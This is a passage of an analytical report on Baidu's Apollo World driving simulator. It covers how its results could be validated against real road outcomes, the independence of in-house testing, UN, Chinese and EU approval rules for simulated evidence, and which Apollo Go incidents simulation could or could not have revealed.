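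Other research on driving simulation has a similar gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality in driving tests, of which 76 per cent tried to reduce it. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the software's behaviour, the vehicle's movement and safety outcomes. Measuring only the images can show that they improved, but not whether the improvement changed any test result.

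Oefinger and colleagues make a measured match between simulated and real outcomes the highest of their five levels of evidence for a world model. Below it, in ascending order, a model has to:

1. produce coherent video
2. respond to commands
3. stay accurate within stated limits, and reject situations outside them
4. let engineers tell the simulator's failures from the driver's

Vista and Epona met the second level and only part of the third. Baidu's demonstrations suggest that Apollo World would also meet the second. The launch coverage describes no limits to the model and no way to detect when a simulated situation goes beyond the training data.

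Baidu could test the match directly by comparing each software version's rate of hard braking or operator takeovers in supervised road tests with its rate in Apollo World. Truly dangerous events would be too rare to use, since a version that has one doesn't reach passengers. The comparison should also include versions that Baidu rejected, because those that passed may be too similar to one another to reveal much.

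The number of versions matters more here than the number of kilometres. With four versions, a correlation between simulated and real results has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With ten versions it has to exceed 0.63, and with thirty, 0.36.

### Evaluations by outsiders

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (智源) introduced an evaluation system called REAL on 24 November 2026, three weeks after Baidu's launch. REAL's 158 indicators cover everything from robot hardware to applications. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that REAL's ranking of world models uses 31 of these indicators and tests 16 models on 1,113 questions.

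Kling 4.0, a closed video model, came first with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3. The institute found that the models were weak in handling spatial reasoning, physical laws, and cause and effect, and said safety and performance in complex scenes also needed work.

Apollo World was almost certainly not among the 16. 智东西 names only Kling 4.0 and MiniMax H3 from the ranking, which it describes as aimed mainly at models that generate video. 钛媒体 discusses Apollo World and REAL in the same article but doesn't connect them. Nothing in the launch coverage suggests that outsiders can run Apollo World, so the institute would have needed Baidu's help to include it.

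The choice of models is slightly odd, because the institute's president, Wang Zhongyuan, had complained in June that many existing evaluations focused on video generation, according to 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026). The low scores are weak evidence about Apollo World, which tracks traffic as numbers and calculates the taxi's movement separately. Einsia AI tested models on physical laws, with examples such as a falling ball and light striking a mirror, and the highest score was 57, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026). Those scores are also weak evidence about Apollo World, because a video model can fail to work out how a pendulum swings and still draw a bus in the position it has been given.

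REAL's results for robots are more relevant to simulated driving tests, because the institute ranked ten robot-control models in simulation and ten on physical robots. Pi0.5 came first in simulation, with 59.83 points on 98 tasks. InternVLA-A1.5 came first on physical robots, with 66.56 points on 50 tasks. The comparison isn't clean, because the tasks differed and the two sets of models may have too, but it still suggests that the best system in a simulator may not be the best in the real world.

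### Baidu as the author of the criteria

A company that writes the criteria can choose ones its product already meets. Baidu's definition of causality describes how Apollo World generates frames, and the persistence criterion suits a system that Baidu demonstrates with complete taxi trips. The list has no separate criterion for whether simulated people make mistakes as often as real people, although any crash-rate estimate depends on this. It also doesn't require a simulator to detect when it is unreliable. 钛媒体 adds that a standard works only if other companies accept it, and that the industry has no agreed pass mark for physical accuracy.

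But the five criteria don't look tailor-made. In July 2026, more than three months before Baidu's event, speakers from six Chinese companies at a forum in Shanghai discussed how to evaluate world models. According to 虎嗅网's *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026), one of them, Wang Hao, proposed judging models by their predictions of what would have happened otherwise, their memory of things that should stay constant, and their speed. These closely match the criteria of interactivity, persistence and real-time speed. Another speaker listed accurate response to actions, physical plausibility and speed.

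Baidu's definition of physical accuracy is also demanding, because it includes whether learned skills still work in the physical world. This requirement could embarrass Baidu more than any other in the definition. If Baidu takes it seriously, overly polite simulated drivers and misleading simulated lidar data also count as failures, since both would make AI Driver worse on the road.

The strongest argument for the list is that anyone with access to a simulator can test all five criteria without knowing how its networks work. Outsiders can already run such tests on NVIDIA's OmniDreams, but only Baidu can currently run them on Apollo World.

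Baidu could allow an outside test without releasing its code. An evaluator would record new drives, send Baidu the first seconds of each one and the car's later commands, and keep the rest secret. Baidu would return many simulated versions of each drive, and the evaluator would compare them with what really happened. The drives would have to come from places and dates outside Apollo World's training data. This would test the simulator only on actions the recorded car took. Testing other actions would still require experiments on real roads, such as the one with taxis that edge forward at random.

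## Whether regulators can accept simulated tests as safety evidence

Wang Liang presented Apollo World as an "examiner" of driving safety, but it belongs to Baidu, whose software it tests, so it lacks the independence an examiner normally has. In a DoNews column, Wei calls it an examiner that is never off duty and describes a single loop of Apollo Go data that both trains and validates AI Driver.

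The shared data would be a problem even if nobody at Baidu wanted the tests to be easy. Baidu trained Apollo World's traffic on Apollo Go's recordings, and probably trained AI Driver partly on them too. If an event is missing from the recordings, AI Driver may handle it badly and Apollo World may be unable to produce it. A police officer waving traffic through a red light may be one such event, since Baidu's description of its simulated pedestrians covers how they cross the street but doesn't mention arm signals. Baidu hasn't said how far the two sets of training data overlap.

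### How a shared blind spot hides faults

Suppose a new version of AI Driver has 100 faults, 10 of which appear only in situations that Apollo World reproduces badly. The virtual tests catch 88 of the other 90 faults but only 2 of these 10. Baidu could truthfully report that its tests catch 90 per cent of faults, although they catch only 20 per cent of the faults specific to the badly reproduced situations.

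Engineers then fix the 90 faults they know about. Of the 10 that remain, 8 are in the blind spot. Repeating the same tests would find none of these 10, and a second set of tests with the same blind spot would help much less than its 90 per cent catch rate suggests.

| Stage | Ordinary faults left | Blind-spot faults left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After the first tests | 2 | 8 | 10 |
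| After a second set with the same blind spot | 0.04 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| After outside tests that catch 70% of every kind instead | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |

The outside tests have a lower catch rate, yet they leave fewer than half as many faults.

Training in Apollo World can increase the share of faults that fall in the blind spot. It removes many ordinary faults before the tests begin, and may also teach AI Driver a few habits that work only in simulation. If the next version starts with 5 ordinary faults and 15 in the blind spot, the same tests catch about 8 of the 20. About 12 faults then reach the road, up from 10, even though the drop in faults found from 90 to 8 looks like progress.

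### Making the tests more independent

Baidu could reserve some real events for tests and train neither the simulator nor the driving software on them. If older driving software made 50 known mistakes in those events and Apollo World reproduced 45 of them, that would be decent evidence for the simulator, but little evidence about its blind spots. If five of the 50 mistakes were in unusual events and Apollo World reproduced only one of those five, the true rate at which it reproduces mistakes in unusual events could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

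If a crash is held back for testing and two taxis recorded it, both recordings have to stay out of training. An event that engineers have used to fix the software is no longer a fair test of it. Apollo Go's recordings can't include situations its cars have never faced, though police crash files and other companies' incident records would fill some of that gap.

Outside testers could choose scenes that Baidu's engineers wouldn't think of, but running those scenes is harder because AI Driver's end-to-end version needs images and lidar points that match Apollo Go's own sensors. An outside laboratory would have to build a sensor generator for Baidu's cars or run its scenes in Apollo World. The second option is much cheaper, but every test would still use Baidu's simulated traffic and images.

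Road tests don't share the simulator's errors, but rare dangers occur in them too seldom to be measured. The tests would be more useful as a cross-check if Baidu recorded Apollo World's predictions before each one. If a taxi then encountered something the simulator had given almost no probability, engineers would have found a blind spot in the simulator, even if the taxi handled it well.

There is still a good case for in-house testing. Baidu's engineers change the software constantly, know where it is weak, and can rerun a failure within minutes, so no outside laboratory could keep up with them. Developers would also be tempted to train for a fixed outside exam. And Baidu has strong reasons to find faults early, since it could lose permits in several cities after a serious crash. These are convincing reasons to rely on in-house testing to find faults, but much weaker reasons to rely on it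 to show that few remain, because Baidu decides when to stop looking and is also waiting to launch.

### The UN rules

Regulators have mostly left testing to manufacturers and added outside checks. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that their systems are soundly designed and comply with traffic rules. Their virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". Simulated tests therefore count as evidence, but manufacturers can't rely on them alone.

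The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to session reports published alongside the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

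Baidu would therefore have to identify which of its safety claims rest on Apollo World and defend the simulator for each of them. To claim that the taxi stops for a visible pedestrian in the rain, Baidu needs the simulator to reproduce friction and images accurately. To claim a low crash rate at busy junctions, it also needs simulated drivers who make mistakes about as often as real ones. The accuracy of the simulated drivers is far harder to show, and Baidu has published no evidence of it.

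The rules exist in two legal forms. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national rules, and UN Regulation No. 185 would let participating countries recognise one another's approvals. According to the official notice (United Nations, 2026), the UN sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to those countries on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Baidu therefore can't obtain an approval under it before the end of January 2027. UN News expected the new framework to take effect about a month after the vote, but the official notice is a better source for Regulation No. 185.

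The guidance on simulation may keep changing after that. The reference list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) gives the latest steps, though its compiler made it with the help of language models and calls it "not authoritative". A UN working party adopted the guidance document in September, and an updated draft followed in November. The guidance covers how to judge a simulator's credibility, but it isn't binding. China, the EU, the United States and four other countries have also asked for authority to amend the rules themselves, with final proposals due by January 2029.

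### China's mandatory standard

China's first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. (A Level 3 car drives itself but can ask a person to take over.) National regulators approved it on 30 July 2026. China's industry ministry (2026) explained in its announcement that the inspection has three parts:

- a review of how the company manages safety
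- a review of the safety file for the product
- confirmation tests by a third-party laboratory, which combines track, road and simulated tests

Each of the three types of test has its own recommended national standard. The company must run all three during development, with adequate facilities.

The outside laboratory removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the independence of the simulated tests depends on whose simulator the laboratory uses, and the ministry doesn't specify this for end-to-end robotaxis in its announcement. The ministry also praises the standard's uniform test scenarios, which make it possible to compare companies but are the easiest kind to practise for.

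China is drafting more specific rules. On 10 November, a week after Baidu showed Apollo World, the country's automotive standards committee published draft guidance on testing end-to-end driving systems, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Comments are open until 10 December. A draft revision of the traffic law would also require automated vehicles to pass an outside test of whether they obey traffic rules before manufacturers could get permission to produce them. The national legislature gave the revision its first reading in August but hasn't enacted it.

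Baidu helped to write T/CTS 34—2025, a voluntary standard from the China Road Traffic Safety Association for simulated tests of whether automated cars obey traffic rules. The other drafters came from the police ministry's road safety research centre, a company in the Meituan delivery group, and a vehicle-testing firm. Companies often help to write technical standards, but if the authorities adopted this one's method for the compulsory test, Baidu would have helped to create the test's rules as well as the simulator and the driving software being tested. What appears to be an earlier draft included a mandatory annex on the simulator's credibility, so the drafters had at least considered whether its results could be trusted.

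*Simulation Credibility Assessment System for Type Approval of Autonomous Driving Products*, by the Chinese researchers Zhang Zihan, Lü Binbin and colleagues (2026), proposes assessing that credibility in four stages: management, analysis, verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a program does what its designers specified, and validation means comparing its results with reality. Verification works well for a braking formula but is much less useful for a network that has learned how cyclists behave, because nobody wrote down the correct behaviour in advance. Most of the evidence for Apollo World's credibility would therefore have to come from validation.

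### Approval in Germany and other new markets

Baidu and the ride-hailing company Lyft announced in August 2025 that they planned to bring Apollo Go's cars to Germany and Britain, subject to approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies directly in Germany and has been in force since September 2022. The latest consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers within a predefined area, as robotaxis do.

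The EU regulation explicitly allows manufacturers to submit results from "virtual toolchains", and requires authorities to assess whether those results are credible. Annex III of the 2022 text names five properties to examine. For Apollo World, they would mean roughly this:

| Property | What Baidu would have to show |
|---|---|
| Capability | Which situations Apollo World can simulate, and the risks of relying on it |
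| Accuracy | How closely its traffic, vehicle movement and sensor data match real measurements |
| Correctness | That its data and programs are sound, and that known faults, such as generated cars that overlap others, don't distort the results |
| Usability | That trained staff run it under a controlled process |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits this taxi in this area, such as a German city instead of Wuhan |

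Baidu may find it hardest to show that its simulated traffic matches real traffic in Hamburg. Most of its driving data comes from mainland China, and drivers in Hamburg may yield in different places and for different reasons. Baidu would need local recordings to make the comparison.

Software updates add to the work. An approved system carries an identification number for the software that matters to its approval, so Baidu couldn't simply reuse old test results for a substantially different version of AI Driver. It would also have to record which version of Apollo World produced each result, because retraining the simulator can change the score that the same driving software receives.

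EU approval alone wouldn't allow the taxis on German streets, because member states can still regulate where and how such vehicles operate. Seyfferth points to Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which also requires an approved operating area. In Hong Kong, road testing has proceeded in stages. According to Wei's column, Apollo Go began a new driverless stage on the airport island in July 2026, with tests at different times of day and in different traffic volumes.

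The human standard a robotaxi has to meet also varies. The UN rules refer to a competent human driver, and China's standard refers to a qualified and attentive one. In the EU text, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations. Ordinary taxi traffic includes tired and distracted drivers, so the EU standard is probably the easiest to meet.

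Baidu couldn't meet a regulator's safety standard by comparing its robotaxis' crash rate in Apollo World with real accident statistics, because simulated drivers who brake too readily would make the taxis look safer than they are. It could instead run a model of a human driver through the same simulated trips, so that overly cautious traffic helps both drivers equally, but regulators would then have to trust that model as well as Apollo World.

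### What a simulator could have caught

Apollo Go's best-known failures differ in how much a traffic simulator could have helped. In July 2024 one of its cars in Wuhan touched a pedestrian who, according to Baidu, was crossing against the light as the car pulled away on green. Apollo World is best suited to failures like this one, which involve interaction between road users. Engineers could vary the pedestrian's speed and starting point to find out when the taxi stops in time. However, they would have to specify that the pedestrian crosses against the light, because each simulated agent makes its most probable movement by default, and most pedestrians wait at a red light.

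On 6 August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a deep construction pit in Chongqing. Bystanders helped the passenger out, and she was not seriously hurt. Local media reported that the site had barriers and warning signs. Whatever the exact cause, driving into a pit is a driving error that a simulator could in principle reveal.

A simulated test might also have missed the pit, because a hole is hard to see and easy to leave out of generated data. From a lidar sensor 2 m above the road and 20 m from a pit 4 m long, the laser can reach only the top 40 cm of the far wall, however deep the pit is. The opening spans less than one degree of the sensor's vertical view, so in a scan with 32 rows spread over 40 degrees, it could fall between two rows. A generator that filled the hole with ordinary asphalt would hardly increase its average error, and the virtual taxi would drive safely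 across. This may be a shared blind spot, since Apollo Go's cars had presumably recorded very few open pits from close up.

A different kind of failure occurred in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic, some of them on elevated roads. Some passengers waited more than an hour. Police said that nobody was hurt and that their preliminary findings pointed to a system malfunction. Such a malfunction could be a lost network connection, a fault in Baidu's cloud or a bad software update. In each case, a simulator that tests one taxi's driving could record a pass because the car stopped as designed.

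To find such a fault in advance, engineers would have to deliberately cut the connection, slow the servers or load a faulty update for many cars at once. They would also have to include the dispatch system in the test, in case it kept sending passengers to stranded taxis. Apollo World can run many virtual taxis, but Baidu hasn't said that they connect to the real dispatch and remote-assistance systems.

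Remote assistance can fail even when every car behaves correctly. If each of 100 taxis needs five minutes of help once every ten hours, the fleet needs 500 minutes of help per 600 minutes, so one person can handle the average load. If all 100 need help at the same moment, that person takes more than eight hours to reach the last one. Waymo had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many cars at dark traffic lights sent requests for confirmation, creating a backlog.

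China's new standard covers remote assistance, TechNode reports. Under Shanghai's measures, in effect since 30 October 2026, companies must send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes. They also need one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. At the one-to-three ratio, 34 officers would need about 15 minutes to clear 100 stopped taxis if each car took five minutes, but they couldn't clear any if the connection had failed.

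Apollo World could still help engineers decide where a taxi should stop when it loses contact, which is one part of the Wuhan problem. A driver at 80 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard travels almost 70 m before stopping. If a taxi has stopped just beyond a bend or the crest of a ramp, the driver may not see it until they are closer than that. Engineers could place stopped taxis along a simulated route, let traffic approach, and identify stretches where a taxi should keep going slowly to a safer place. The result would depend on the simulation including drivers who sometimes look away.
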